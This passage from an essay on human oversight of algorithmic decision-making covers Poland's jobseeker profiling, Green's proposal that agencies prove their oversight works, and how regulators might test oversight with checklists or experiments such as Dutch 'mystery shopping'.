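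From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories, which advisers had formal authority to change. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a summary of a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, says that workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation often prevented advisers from intervening effectively. The Dutch guidance adds that a trainer had warned staff not to correct the categories because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

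Green's critics could also cite this case. The service gave its advisers little time for oversight and made it risky, so their failure doesn't show that people are incapable of it. Allegheny's screeners, who had half an hour and access to the family's records, made up for many of the tool's faulty scores. On this view, the law should demand the conditions that make oversight work, as the Dutch guidance tries to do with its questions about time, information and authority. But agencies often buy a tool to save staff time, and requiring a thorough review of every case may remove most of the saving.

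Another reply is that officials exercise discretion and answer for the result, as well as catching errors. Green does not argue for full automation, and these are good reasons to keep officials in the process but not to adopt a faulty tool.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting a tool, the agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. That evidence would require testing the official and the tool together, since testing the model alone doesn't show how people use it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

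An override button that staff use now and then would probably satisfy an inspector with a checklist. But a trial could show that the same staff make better decisions without the tool, and no inspection of the screen would reveal that.

Regulators have started to suggest such tests. The Dutch draft recommends "mystery shopping", in which an agency feeds staff wrong outputs to see whether they notice. If an agency plants 50 errors and staff catch 30, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. The agency would also have to check how often staff reject correct outputs, or it might reward people who distrust everything. Staff who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual.

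*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the choice regulators face under Article 14 between checklists and experiments. Checklists are easy to apply and take few resources, but regulators who use them may approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments measure whether oversight works, but they take more resources, and a result from one office may not hold in a busier one or after the supplier updates the model. Someone also has to choose a pass mark, because none of these laws sets the share of a tool's errors that an official must catch.
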